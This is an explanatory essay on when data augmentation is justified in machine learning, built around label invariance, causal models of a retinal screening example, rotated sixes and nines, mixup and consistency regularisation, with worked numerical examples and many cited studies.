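# When data augmentation is justified: label invariance, its causal formulations, and transformations that break it

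## Augmentation, interventions and counterfactuals

Data augmentation adds slightly altered copies of existing examples to a machine learning model's training data, usually with the original labels. For example, a photograph of a cat can be shifted a few pixels to the left and added as another photograph of a cat. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace related ideas back to a 1992 program by Baird that computed degraded versions of an image. Augmentation is now routine in training image classifiers, and people also use it on text and speech.

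The usual justification for data augmentation is that altering the input doesn't change its label. This is obvious for a slightly shifted image of a cat, but much less so for a darkened medical scan or a sentence with one word swapped. Several researchers have tried to define the condition precisely by asking what caused the input. Their work relies on a few ideas about cause and effect, which are easier to understand after seeing how augmentation affects training.

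### What training minimises

Supervised learning starts from n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is its label. A model f turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad that prediction is, given the label. Ordinary training looks for the f with the lowest average loss:

minimise over f:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Augmented training needs one more ingredient, a collection of transformations and a rule for drawing from it at random. Write t for a transformation and 𝔼ₜ for the average over random draws of t. The objective becomes:

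minimise over f:  (1/n) Σᵢ 𝔼ₜ[ ℓ( f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) ]

Training approximates that inner average rather than computing it exactly. At each small step, the program takes a handful of examples, draws a fresh t for each, and adjusts f to lower the loss on t(x). Chen and colleagues point out that these steps, on average, lower the augmented objective, so drawing one random t at a time can replace training on all the copies. If the transformations include "do nothing", training also uses the original examples.

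The formula applies t to x and leaves y unchanged, so it assumes that y is still the correct label for the transformed input. Some tasks need a different rule. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) explains that if the label is an outline a radiologist drew around a tumour, mirroring the scan means mirroring the outline too. In both cases, the concern is whether the new pair of input and label is correct.

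There is a second way to use altered copies, called consistency regularisation. It keeps the ordinary loss on the originals and adds a penalty whenever the model gives different outputs on an example and its altered copy:

minimise over f:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ) + λ (1/n) Σᵢ 𝔼ₜ[ d( f(xᵢ), f(t(xᵢ)) ) ]

Here d measures the distance between two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) write the two objectives side by side in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*. Their penalty applies the same idea to the model's internal representations of the two inputs instead of its final outputs.

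Suppose a photograph has the label "diseased", and the model gives disease a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on a darkened copy. With the common loss −log p, the two losses are about 0.11 and 0.51, and training on the copy pushes the 0.6 up towards 1. The consistency penalty only pushes the two probabilities together. It would also vanish if the model gave 0.2 on both, so the loss on the original has to push the predictions towards the right answer. But the penalty does not depend on the label y, so one can compute it on unlabelled images.

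*Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (Botev, Bauer and De, 2022) distinguishes implicit from explicit invariance. A function is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. Training on augmented copies encourages this implicitly, because the model has to predict the same label from every copy, while a penalty on differences between the outputs encourages it explicitly. The two methods can be combined.

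Consistency regularisation also relies on the assumption about labels, even though its penalty contains no label. If darkening a photograph changes the correct label, a model that gives identical outputs for the two versions must be wrong about one of them. Yang and colleagues therefore allow the penalty's weight, λ, to grow without limit when the transformation does not change the label's distribution, but require a finite λ when it does.

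### A photograph of a retina, and what produced it

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Clinics screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) followed nurses in eleven clinics in Thailand who were using a model that reads these photographs. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) uses that study as its running example. The example is useful because the causes of the picture are easy to name.

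Disease affects how a retinal photograph looks, since damaged vessels show up in it. Room lighting also affects it. Tench-Norbal (2023), in *Taking good retinal images for DR screening*, warns that a brightly lit room can over-expose the centre of the image and darken its edges, and recommends a darkened room. Lighting does not cause retinopathy, so it is a nuisance factor, meaning a cause of the input that does not cause the label.

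In an extended version of the example, with invented numbers, two districts each send 1,000 patients for screening. Diabetes care in the northern district has been poor for years, so 40% of its patients have retinopathy. Its clinic uses a busy shared room, where the nurse leaves the light on for 90% of the photographs. In the southern district, 10% of patients have retinopathy and the light is on for 10% of the photographs. Within each district, whether the nurse leaves the light on does not depend on whether the patient is ill.

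A structural causal model writes such a story down as a set of equations, one per variable, each saying how that variable arises from its direct causes and some independent noise. This story needs four:

- U := N₁ (the patient's district)
- Y := g(U, N₂) (disease, 1 or 0)
- Z := h(U, N₃) (room light, 1 for on and 0 for off)
- X := k(Y, Z, N₄) (the photograph)

The sign := means "gets its value from", so one cannot reverse these equations as one would in algebra. The photograph gets its value from the disease, not the other way round. The N's stand for everything the model leaves out.

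District is a confounder, a common cause of two variables (here lighting and retinopathy) that makes them correlated though neither causes the other. The light was on for 900 northern and 100 southern patients, of whom 360 + 10 = 370 have retinopathy. It was off for 100 northern and 900 southern patients, of whom 40 + 90 = 130 have it. So the rate of disease is 37% among patients photographed with the light on and 13% among the rest. Because lighting is correlated with the label, it counts as a spurious nuisance factor.

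A model that minimises average loss on these photographs will very likely learn this association, and by the standard it was trained on it should. In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) note that a model would waste information if it ignored a useful association without being instructed to. Relying on the association becomes a problem when something changes. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates reasonably well across European countries. Stork numbers can therefore be used to guess a country's birth rate, but importing storks would not raise it.

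### Intervening, and imagining

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. We write do(Z = 0) for an order that every clinic switch off the light. In the model, this replaces the equation for Z with Z := 0 and leaves the other three unchanged. The order changes the photographs but not the disease, because Z does not appear in the equation for Y. Under do(Z = 0), 25% of patients therefore have retinopathy, the overall rate of 500 in 2,000, and do(Z = 1) would give the same rate. This differs from observing that the light is off without intervening, where the rate is 13%. After the order, a model that had learned to judge by the lighting alone would estimate everyone's risk at about half its true value.

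A counterfactual concerns one particular case: what this same photograph would have been had the light been off. Kaddour and colleagues set out the standard procedure, which has three steps called abduction, action and prediction. To keep the arithmetic simple, let X be just the average brightness of the picture, and suppose that

X := 100 + 30Z − 5Y + N₄

where N₄ averages zero. One patient has retinopathy, sat in a lit room, and has a photograph of brightness 118. Abduction means working out the noise from what happened: 118 = 100 + 30 − 5 + N₄, so N₄ is −7, because of dust on the lens, perhaps. Action means setting Z to 0. Prediction means running the equation again with the same patient and the same dust, which gives 100 − 5 − 7 = 88. The intervention do(Z = 0), by contrast, describes the whole population and fresh noise, with an average brightness of just under 99. It has nothing to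 say about this patient's dust.

In this toy world, subtracting 30 from the brightness of any photograph taken in a lit room produces exactly the picture that the camera would have taken in the dark. Wang and Veitch propose interpreting a transformation t used for augmentation in the same way, as the effect on the input of changing one of its causes.

In real photographs, according to Tench-Norbal, a bright room makes the centre too light and the edges too dark, so dimming the whole picture evenly would correct the centre and make the edges worse. The patient's pupil also widens in the dark and lets in more of the camera's flash. A picture can be dark for reasons other than the room's lighting. A small pupil gives a dark, blurred image, and *Distribution of Pupil Size and Associated Factors* (Kiel, Grabitz and colleagues, 2022) found smaller pupils in older people and in people with diabetes.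 If older patients also have more retinopathy, pupil size cannot be part of the noise term N₄, which the model takes to be independent of everything else, and has to be added as a separate variable. Image brightness and room lighting are different variables, even though a brightness filter is the natural tool for imitating a change of lighting.

The word "counterfactual" needs some care, because much of the medical imaging literature uses it for any edit that changes some feature of an image and keeps the rest recognisable. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, call such edits image counterfactuals and keep the term causal counterfactual for the output of the three-step procedure. They also separate three ways of deciding what else should change when someone changes one variable. Take a photograph of a healthy eye and ask for the diseased version:

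- A deterministic method changes the disease and holds every other variable fixed, including the lighting.
- An undirected method follows the correlations in the data. Since 74% of the diseased patients sat in a lit room, against 42% of the healthy ones, it will tend to turn the light on too.
- A causal method changes only what lies downstream of the disease. No arrow runs from Y to Z, so the lighting stays as it was.

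The deterministic and causal methods agree on this graph but may disagree on another. In Wang and Veitch's example, the nurse may be more likely to leave the light on for a patient with worse eyesight. If retinopathy damaged the eyesight, there is a path from the disease to the light switch, and the causal method should sometimes turn the light on. The correct edited picture therefore depends on the arrows in the graph, which the picture doesn't show.

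### Which way the arrow runs

In the retinal model, the label causes the input, so the computer must infer the cause from its effect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) named this anti-causal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Their standard example is a handwritten digit, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Causal prediction infers an effect from its cause, as when biologists use a stretch of genome to predict how the cell will splice it.

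Castro and colleagues distinguish causal from anti-causal image tasks by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of the skin would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the result from the photograph is anti-causal. The edit might well change a dermatologist's diagnosis made from the photograph, so predicting that diagnosis is causal. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters (2021)* similarly sorts text tasks by whether an annotator produced the label after reading the text or a writer produced the text from some hidden property.

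This matters for retinal photographs because "retinopathy" in a dataset can describe either the state of the patient's eye or what a human grader wrote after looking at the photograph. If a filter darkens the photograph until the vessels disappear, the patient is as ill as before, so the label "diseased" is still true of the eye, even though the best estimate of the probability of disease from a black picture is the overall rate of 25%. But the grader would have written "ungradable", so the old label is false if it is meant to record the grader's verdict.

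Castro and colleagues regard augmentation as suitable for both causal and anti-causal tasks because it supplies new pairs of input and label, whereas unlabelled data supply only new inputs. This seems right but incomplete, because the new pairs rest on an assumption that y is still the correct label for t(x), not on measurement. If that assumption is false, augmentation adds errors to the data.

Whether the pair (t(x), y) is a correct training example depends on facts about the world that the data alone often can't settle. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues note that with only two variables, and no further assumptions, the joint distribution is compatible with either one causing the other. Kaddour and colleagues warn that many causal assumptions are impossible to test with the data at hand. In the room light example, someone could photograph the same patient with the light on and then off,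 and compare the second picture with the dimmed copy of the first. For a reworded product review or an altered row in a table of hospital records, there is usually no equivalent second observation to collect.

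## What it means for a transformation to preserve the label

Researchers have written the condition that y is still the correct label for t(x) in several ways that are not equivalent, so a transformation can meet one version and fail another. Most of the literature uses one of four:

- Exact invariance: y(t(x)) = y(x) for every possible input x, where y(x) is the correct label of x.
- Conditional invariance: p(y | t(x)) = p(y | x), where p(y | x) gives the probability of each label for a given input.
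- Invariance on the data: y(t(x)) = y(x) for every x that can occur in the data, meaning every x with p(x) > 0.
- Safety: the probability that y(t(x)) = y(x) when one draws x from the data and t from the augmentation at random.

Exact invariance is the simplest condition to state, but it is also the hardest to meet. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) uses this condition and gives the example that rotating a picture never changes whether it shows a cat or a dog. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2017) considers it unrealistic to assume that every sequence of operations preserves the label of every input, and notes that many augmentations used in practice violate this assumption.

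Conditional invariance can hold even when the input doesn't determine the label. If 70% of the patients whose retinal photographs look like x have retinopathy, there is no single correct y(x), but we can still require that 70% of those whose photographs look like t(x) have it. Yang and colleagues define a label-invariant augmentation this way. Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020), in *WeMix*, use the same condition to separate label-preserving augmentation from label-mixing methods such as mixup, which averages two inputs and their labels. Chen and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the joint distribution of inputs and labels stays the same, at least approximately. Upside-down cats would then have to be about as common as upright ones, although the label "cat" is correct even if they are rare.

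Conditional invariance is awkward because p(y | x) depends on the population as well as the picture. In the two-district example, suppose a photograph is too blurred to show any vessels, and that such failures are equally common among ill and healthy patients. The patient's chance of retinopathy is then 37% if the room light was on and 13% if it was off. A filter that perfectly imitated switching off the light would therefore break conditional invariance in these data, even though it doesn't change whether the patient has retinopathy. This is one reason to define label preservation through nuisance factors instead.

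Invariance on the data leaves out inputs that never arise. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) assumes that some function labels the natural data without error and is constant on the orbit of each natural input, which is the input together with everything the transformations can turn it into. So two natural inputs in the same orbit can't have different labels. A collection of digits with 6s but no 9s could meet this condition under a half-turn, but would stop meeting it if someone added a 9 that was an upside-down copy of one of the 6s.

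*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) classifies a transformation by whether the transformed input occurs in the data and, if it does, whether it has the same label. A half-turn is correct for a 0, because the result is also a natural digit with the same label, but incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 doesn't occur in the data. In the extrinsic case the data provide no value for p(y | t(x)), so whether to label the upside-down digit a 4 is a matter of convention. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) adopts the same classification.

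Ratner and colleagues base their method on a weaker assumption that permits such cases. A transformation may either keep the label or send the input to a "null class" of things outside the distribution of interest. They expect that ordinary image operations will often turn a picture of a plane into garbage but almost never into a car. To demonstrate this, they took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and searched at random for the sequence of operations that best moved each one into another class, as judged by a trained classifier. The results rarely resembled the target class, and many no longer looked like normal images.

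The term "safety" comes from Shorten and Khoshgoftaar (2019), in *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*. Researchers working on text adopted it, including Bayer, Kaufhold and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing*, and Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*. It suits text because, as Pluščec and Šnajder note, changing one word can change the meaning of a whole sentence, so many methods are very likely to preserve the label but don't guarantee it. Measured rates of label preservation for text vary a good deal between methods. Bayer and colleagues add that a known uncertainty can be written into the label, for example as 90% positive and 10% negative.

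Safety is an average over examples, so it can hide classes for which a transformation always breaks the label. If 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of a set of digits, a half-turn has a safety of at most 80%, but its safety for 6s and 9s is zero. A method that ruined one in five of all the digits at random would also have a safety of 80%. van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, avoid this averaging in a related condition on the model, which they call insensitivity. It requires that, for each input, a random transformation has only a small probability of changing the model's output by more than a set amount. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024) instead sets an exact requirement for some inputs (such as all digits except 6 and 9) and an approximate one for the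 rest.

### Why exact invariance to small changes is too much to ask

Let r be a rotation by 10 degrees, and suppose that it preserves the label of every possible image. A rotated image is itself an image, so the supposition applies to it as well:

y(x) = y(r(x)) = y(r(r(x))) = … = y(r¹⁸(x))

Suppose that rotating an image by 10 degrees never changes its label. Eighteen of these rotations make a half-turn, which turns a printed 6 into a printed 9, so the two would need to have the same label. They don't, so at least one of the 10-degree rotations between the 6 and the 9 must change the label. A smaller angle doesn't help, because 180 rotations of one degree also make a half-turn. Van der Wilk and colleagues state the general rule that a function that is exactly invariant to some transformations is also invariant to any combination of them.

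Limiting the angle doesn't help either. If rotations of up to 90 degrees either way are allowed, two allowed rotations of 60 degrees make 120, which is over the limit. Romero and Lohit (2021) run into the same problem in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, where they design neural networks that respect only some rotations. The networks generally respect those rotations only approximately, and do so exactly only if the rotations form a group, as the four quarter-turns do. The effects of different operations also add up. Ratner and colleagues mention that blurring and zooming may lose too much of the picture when applied together.

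The problem goes away if invariance is required only for images in the data, rather than for every possible image. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) remark in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* that the label of a 6 is rotationally invariant "up until it becomes a '9'", and they built a dataset that shows where the chain of rotations breaks. Each picture shows one of two video-game characters, tilted by at most 45 degrees from either upright or upside-down, and the label records which character it is and which way up. Every picture in the dataset keeps its label under any rotation of up to 45 degrees. For example, a picture tilted 40 degrees from upright still counts as upright after a further 40-degree rotation, which brings it to 80 degrees. Another 40-degree rotation brings it to 120 degrees, which counts as upside-down. This is consistent with invariance on the data, because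 no picture in the dataset is tilted by 80 degrees and so the invariance doesn't cover the second rotation.

Augmentation normally needs only this weaker condition, since training starts from a natural x each time and applies one draw of t. (If the program chains several operations, the whole chain counts as t.) Label errors can also add up when a transformation is repeated. Even if a 10-degree rotation kept 99% of labels at every stage, eighteen of them could change as many as 18%. A rate measured only on natural images doesn't limit how many labels change at later stages, when the images have already been rotated.

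So whether rotation preserves the label depends on the angle and the dataset. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar believe that every image operation will change labels at some strength. That strength also varies within a dataset, since a sloppy, slanted 6 may lose its label at a smaller angle than a neat one. Staying well below the limit has a drawback too. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, measure the strength of an augmentation by the furthest it can move any input. In their analysis, small movements keep the augmented data close to the original distribution but do little to reduce overfitting, while large ones make the model less dependent on individual training examples but introduce bias.

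### The same picture with different labels

Whether a transformation preserves the label also depends on the task. The hooded crow has a grey body and the carrion crow is black all over, so darkening the grey parts of a hooded crow produces a fair picture of a carrion crow. The labels "bird" and "crow" are still correct, but the species label is now wrong. Benton and colleagues also use a set of face photographs, each rotated at random, in which the label is the angle of rotation. Any further rotation makes that label wrong, though a label giving the person's name would still be correct.

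Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on whether the label describes the scene in front of the camera, the contents of the picture, or what an annotator would write after seeing it. Suppose a photograph of a park has a dog in one corner and the label "dog", and a random crop keeps only the grass. There was a dog in front of the camera, but there is none in the cropped picture, and an annotator who saw only the crop would not write "dog". If heavy blurring instead turns the dog into a brown smudge, the picture arguably still contains a dog, but an annotator who saw only the blurred version couldn't tell.

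In medicine, people often care about the patient's true state, which cropping or blurring an image doesn't change. In the example of the blacked-out retinal photograph, the label is still true of the patient, but the image now supports only a 25% chance of disease, the overall rate. If the clear photograph implied a 95% chance, conditional invariance fails badly.

Suppose someone blurs all 2,000 photographs from the two districts into the same grey disc. The discs would do no harm as ordinary training examples. Five hundred are labelled "diseased" and 1,500 "healthy", so a model that minimises the usual loss learns to predict a 25% chance of disease for a grey disc, which is correct. This works only because the diseased and healthy patients' photographs were all blurred. If someone blurred only the diseased patients' photographs, to get more examples of the rarer class, the model would learn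 that a grey disc means certain disease. Consistency regularisation would go wrong even if all the photographs were blurred, because it trains the model to give the same answer for a clear photograph and its blurred version, when the right answers differ.

Preserving the true state is therefore too weak a test to use alone. When the label is a cause of the input, no edit to the file can change it, so every edit passes. Even the half-turn passes if the label of a handwritten digit means the number the writer intended, because turning the page doesn't change what the writer meant. The composition argument requires the label to be a function of the image, but the writer's intention isn't one, since the same image could come from an upright 9 or an upside-down 6. Editing text can be worse than producing a grey disc, because it can reverse the evidence. Deleting "not" from "the food was not good"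 leaves the customer as dissatisfied as before, but the sentence now suggests that the customer liked the food.

If the label is what an annotator would say on seeing the altered input, both the crop and the blur change it. Ratner and colleagues' null class and a grader's verdict of "ungradable" both fit this definition. It is also practical to check, because one can show people the altered inputs and ask for the label. When the label is the patient's true state, asking people about the altered photograph reveals only how much evidence is left.

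### Transformations that cannot be undone

Much of the theory assumes that the transformations form a group: the set includes doing nothing, applying any two members in succession is equivalent to applying a single member, and each member has an inverse in the set. Rotations form a group, and *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) points out that many common augmentations are built from transformations that do. For digital images, these properties hold only approximately. A quarter-turn of a square image is perfectly reversible, but a 10-degree turn requires estimating new pixel values and usually cuts off the corners.

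Cropping an image or deleting words from a sentence destroys information, so these transformations have no inverse. The composition argument still applies because it doesn't need one. If deleting any one word preserved the label of every text, then deleting all the words one at a time would preserve it too. This would reduce a positive review and a negative review to the same empty text, so both would have the same label. Exact invariance to deletion is therefore possible only if every text has the same label. Blacking out single pixels has the same consequence for images.

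Conditional invariance can still hold when t turns two different inputs x and x′ into the same result z, but only if their label probabilities were already equal, because the definition requires p(y | z) to equal both p(y | x) and p(y | x′). Trimming a blank border usually meets this requirement, but a crop that reduces a diseased eye and a healthy eye to the same patch does not. A reversible transformation never merges two inputs, so the restriction doesn't affect it. Chen and colleagues' theory uses a stronger condition, that the transformation leave the distribution of the data exactly unchanged, and they note that random noise can never meet it.

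Invariance on the data has a similar restriction. When the transformations form a group, their orbits divide all possible inputs into separate families. Crops don't divide them so neatly, because a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat may both contain the same patch of grass, and neither photograph can be recovered from it. No function can give that patch both labels. If photographs with different labels never share a crop, the definition works for crops too, and part of the theory carries over. Shao and colleagues work out roughly how many examples the best possible method needs when some available model fits all the transformed data, and their result requires only that the transformations include leaving the input unchanged.

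Safety is the share of altered inputs whose old label is still correct, so the transformations don't have to form a group, and there is no restriction on merging inputs. Measuring safety does require someone to decide the correct label for each altered input. If cropping a photo of a dog leaves only grass, two people who disagree about the correct label will report different rates for the same crops.

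## Does augmentation need an invariant label?

The usual argument for requiring an invariant label goes like this:

- Training on t(x) with the old label y pushes the model towards giving the same output for x and t(x).
- If the correct label of t(x) is not y, the extra example teaches the model a wrong answer.
- So augmentation is valid only if t leaves the label unchanged.

If "valid" means that every added example is correctly labelled, the conclusion is true almost by definition when the original labels are kept. But it is false if "valid" means that the trained model does better on new data, because mislabelled copies can improve a model and correctly labelled ones can make it worse.

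### How far training pushes towards invariance

Augmentation pushes a model towards invariance, but how far depends on how often it applies the transformation. Suppose that in some typeface a 9 is exactly a 6 after a half-turn, the two digits are equally common, and augmentation gives each training example a half-turn with probability q. A training image that looks like a 6 is either an unturned 6 or a turned 9, and a share 1 − q of these images have the label "6". The best possible model therefore gives "6" a probability of 1 − q on this image and q on the image that looks like a 9. The two probabilities are equal, and the model is invariant, only when q is 1/2. At q = 0.2 they are 80% and 20%, so the model is still far from invariant.

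Augmentation also does more than encourage invariance. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CINIC-10, a larger set of small photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. For each augmentation they calculated an exchange rate, which is the number of photographs needed to reach the same accuracy without augmentation divided by the number used with it. Random left-to-right flips had a rate of 1.88, so training on 48,000 photographs with flips was equivalent to training on about 90,000 without.

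They then built networks that are exactly invariant to these flips, for example by averaging the predictions for a photograph and its mirror image. On small and medium training sets, these networks did worse without augmentation than an ordinary network did with it, which suggests that invariance is not the only benefit of augmentation. The invariant networks caught up only as the data grew.

Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness. Fresh random copies keep the training steps noisy until late in training, and the noisier runs ended at flatter solutions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the loss. Their flatness score, which measures how far the parameters can move before the loss reaches a set level, was 11.4 without augmentation, 16.3 with random flips and crops, and 10.1 when training drew from four frozen copies of each photograph. Researchers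 associate flat solutions with better performance on new data, though this is only a correlation. This benefit does not depend on whether the label is invariant.

### Sixes and nines

The claim that a changed label teaches a wrong answer is true of the individual example. Whether the model ends up giving wrong answers depends on what else it sees. Suppose all ten digits are equally common, and that people will use the finished model only on upright digits. With unlimited training data, the best classifier does as follows:

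| Chance of a half-turn (q) | Training images with a wrong label | Probability given to "6" on an upright 6 | Errors on upright digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 40% | 20% |

At q = 0.5 the training data make 6s and 9s indistinguishable, so the classifier can only guess and gets half of them wrong, which is 10% of all digits. At q = 0.2 the most common label for each image is still the right one, so the classifier makes no errors. But its probabilities are wrong, since a clear 6 should get 100%. If a post office sent every digit below 90% certainty to a human checker, that person would have to look at a fifth of all digits unnecessarily.

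A method that mislabels 10% of the copies of every digit at random produces as many wrong labels as half-turns do at q = 0.5. But each image still comes with its correct label 90% of the time, so the best classifier makes no errors. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on which images get them as well as on how many there are. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, augmentation can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for particular classes.

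Rare classes are especially vulnerable when augmentation makes one class look like another. If 9s were five times as common as 6s, then even at q = 0.2 there would be 100 turned 9s for every 80 unturned 6s, so the best classifier for the augmented data would call every 6 a 9.

Wang and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error of models that are exactly invariant. Such a model must give every input in an orbit the same label, so it does best by choosing the most common label in each orbit. Its error is at least the share of the data that has some other label. This minimum is 10% if 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the data, and 5% if they make up 15% and 5%. A model trained with q = 0.2 can have a lower error because it isn't invariant.

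Flipping does serious damage even with real handwriting, which is messier than this typeface. Geiping and colleagues trained on 48,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and flipped each one left to right half the time. The exchange rate was 0.40, so training on about 19,000 unflipped digits would have worked as well. For top-to-bottom flips, the rate was 0.23. On a collection of handwritten letters, where b and d are mirror images, the rate for left-to-right flips was 0.16.

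### Leaving the data without changing class

Most half-turned digits don't turn into other digits. Ratner and colleagues write their weaker assumption, which allows for such cases, as

y(t(x)) ∈ { y(x), y∅ }

where y∅ stands for the null class. A half-turned 4 satisfies this and a half-turned 6 doesn't.

The practical advantage is that one can judge whether an edit has turned an image into garbage without knowing its label. Ratner and colleagues train two networks against each other on unlabelled images. One proposes sequences of small operations, such as rotating by five degrees, and the other is trained to distinguish the results from real images. The objective also favours sequences that change the image a lot, since otherwise the first network could just rotate left and then right again. On a tenth of CIFAR-10, the method gained 4.0 percentage points of accuracy over a standard hand-designed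 augmentation, and on mammograms it gained 3.4 points over random combinations of the same operations.

Their search through CIFAR-10 is reasonable evidence for the assumption when the classes are as different as planes and cars. It is much weaker evidence when the classes are as similar as hooded and carrion crows, or when the data is text, where deleting a random word may delete "not".

Copies outside the data have also not been shown to be harmless. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) distinguishes symmetries that take inputs outside the data, which may help learning, from symmetries that link inputs with different labels, which it calls "necessarily detrimental". Geiping and colleagues found a case where copies outside the data clearly helped. They took one photograph from each CIFAR-10 class and made a new ten-class task in which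 each class consisted of rotations of one photograph. Rotation can't produce random crops, so the cropped copies lay entirely outside the data, but they greatly improved recognition of unseen rotations. However, Wang and colleagues show theoretically that symmetries that take inputs outside the data can also do harm.

### Changing the label along with the input

An augmented copy doesn't have to keep its original label. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a good training example if it is relabeled "9", so requiring invariance would discard correct data. To label the copy correctly, one only needs to know how the transformation changes the label.

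Mixup takes this further by blending two examples and their labels in the same proportion α:

x̄ = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂  and  ȳ = αy₁ + (1 − α)y₂

With α = 0.7, mixing a cat photo with a dog photo gives a double exposure labelled "70% cat, 30% dog". It is hard to say whether that label is correct, because cameras don't normally produce such pictures and a person might just call this one "cat".

Xu and colleagues analyse augmentation that produces incorrect labels. They define the data bias, δ, as the largest distance, over all inputs, between the augmented label and the correct one, each written as a list of class probabilities. If a model trains only on the augmented data, their bound on its excess loss has a term proportional to δ² that further training does not remove. If it trains on n original examples instead, the bound shrinks roughly as log(n)/n. The original data therefore have the better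 guarantee once δ² exceeds some multiple of log(n)/n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 original examples divides log(n)/n by 60, so the tolerable bias falls about eightfold.

This compares two upper bounds, so the actual losses could be in the opposite order. Because δ is a maximum, it also doesn't reflect how often labels change. For half-turned 6s and 9s, δ is the same at q = 0.01 and q = 0.5, although only q = 0.5 causes errors. The practical advice is still sensible. One of the proposed remedies, AugDrop, trains the model on augmented data first and then on the originals alone, which gives it a chance to unlearn what it learned from the wrong labels.

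### When the label is slightly wrong

Consistency regularisation never attaches the old label to the altered copy, which makes it more forgiving when the label changes a little. Go back to the 6s and 9s, and let the model give a score that should be 1 for a 6 and 0 for a 9. Use squared error for the loss and the squared difference between outputs for the penalty. The original labels pull the two scores apart while the penalty, with weight λ, pulls them together. The best score for a 6 works out as

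(1 + 2λ) / (1 + 4λ)

The score for a 6 is 0.75 at λ = 0.25 and 0.6 at λ = 1, and the score for a 9 is one minus that. The model still scores 6s above 0.5 and 9s below it for any finite λ, and only an infinite penalty would make the two scores equal.

Yang and colleagues prove something similar for linear regression. Let M measure how much the augmentation changes the correct answers, and let N be the number of original examples. Their results have this form:

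- ordinary augmentation: excess error ≥ (a term that shrinks with N) + M²
- penalty with the best λ: excess error ≤ σ²(d − d_aug)/N + M·C/√N

Here d is the number of features, d_aug is the number of directions in which the augmentation moves the inputs, σ² is the noise in the labels, and C depends on the noise and the data. With unlimited data, the penalised model's error goes to zero, but the M² term in ordinary augmentation's error remains because the model is still trained on wrong labels.

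They also ran an experiment on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They remark that in practice augmentations almost always alter the label distribution, so they kept λ finite. The model was 62.8% accurate without augmentation and 69.4% accurate with ordinary augmentation. With the penalty, accuracy was 68.6% at λ = 1, 70.6% at λ = 5 and 68.7% at λ = 20. If they are right about the labels, these results are a counterexample to the claim that augmentation is useful only when the label is invariant.

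The penalty did not always beat ordinary augmentation. When they applied ten transformations in a row to each photograph, the penalty reached 69.0% and ordinary augmentation 69.7%. They suspect the penalty was forcing agreement between pictures whose labels differed. But they fixed λ at 10 for this comparison, and the theorem assumes the best λ, so a smaller penalty might have done better.

### Labels that were wrong from the start

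Augmentation can teach a network something useful even when the labels contain no information. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) gave every CIFAR-10 training photograph a random label and trained a network until it had memorised all the labels. They then discarded its final layers and used the remaining ones to convert each photograph into a list of numbers. They classified each new photograph using the correct labels of the 20 training photographs with the most similar lists.

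This was right 76.2% of the time if the network had been trained with augmentation (including mixup) and 12.4% if it had been trained without it. An untrained network scored 40.6%. The paper's explanation is that the network lacked the capacity to memorise every altered copy separately, so it had to learn which copies came from the same photograph, and that required features useful for recognising objects.

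So part of what a network learns from augmentation comes from grouping the copies together, whatever label they share. The random labels still did harm, because the network's last layers had fitted the noise and its own predictions were no better than guessing. The good features became useful only once someone supplied correct labels.

Zheng and Teng (2026) conclude in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* that when some training labels are wrong, the risks of augmentation may outweigh its benefits. Augmentation adds a term to their error bounds, even if the labels are clean, and the term is proportional to the average distance between an input and its altered copy. But shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values without changing its label, so this distance is a poor guide to whether augmentation does harm. A looser upper bound also doesn't mean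 a larger error, and Zheng and Teng acknowledge that some of their bounds don't show which risk is larger.

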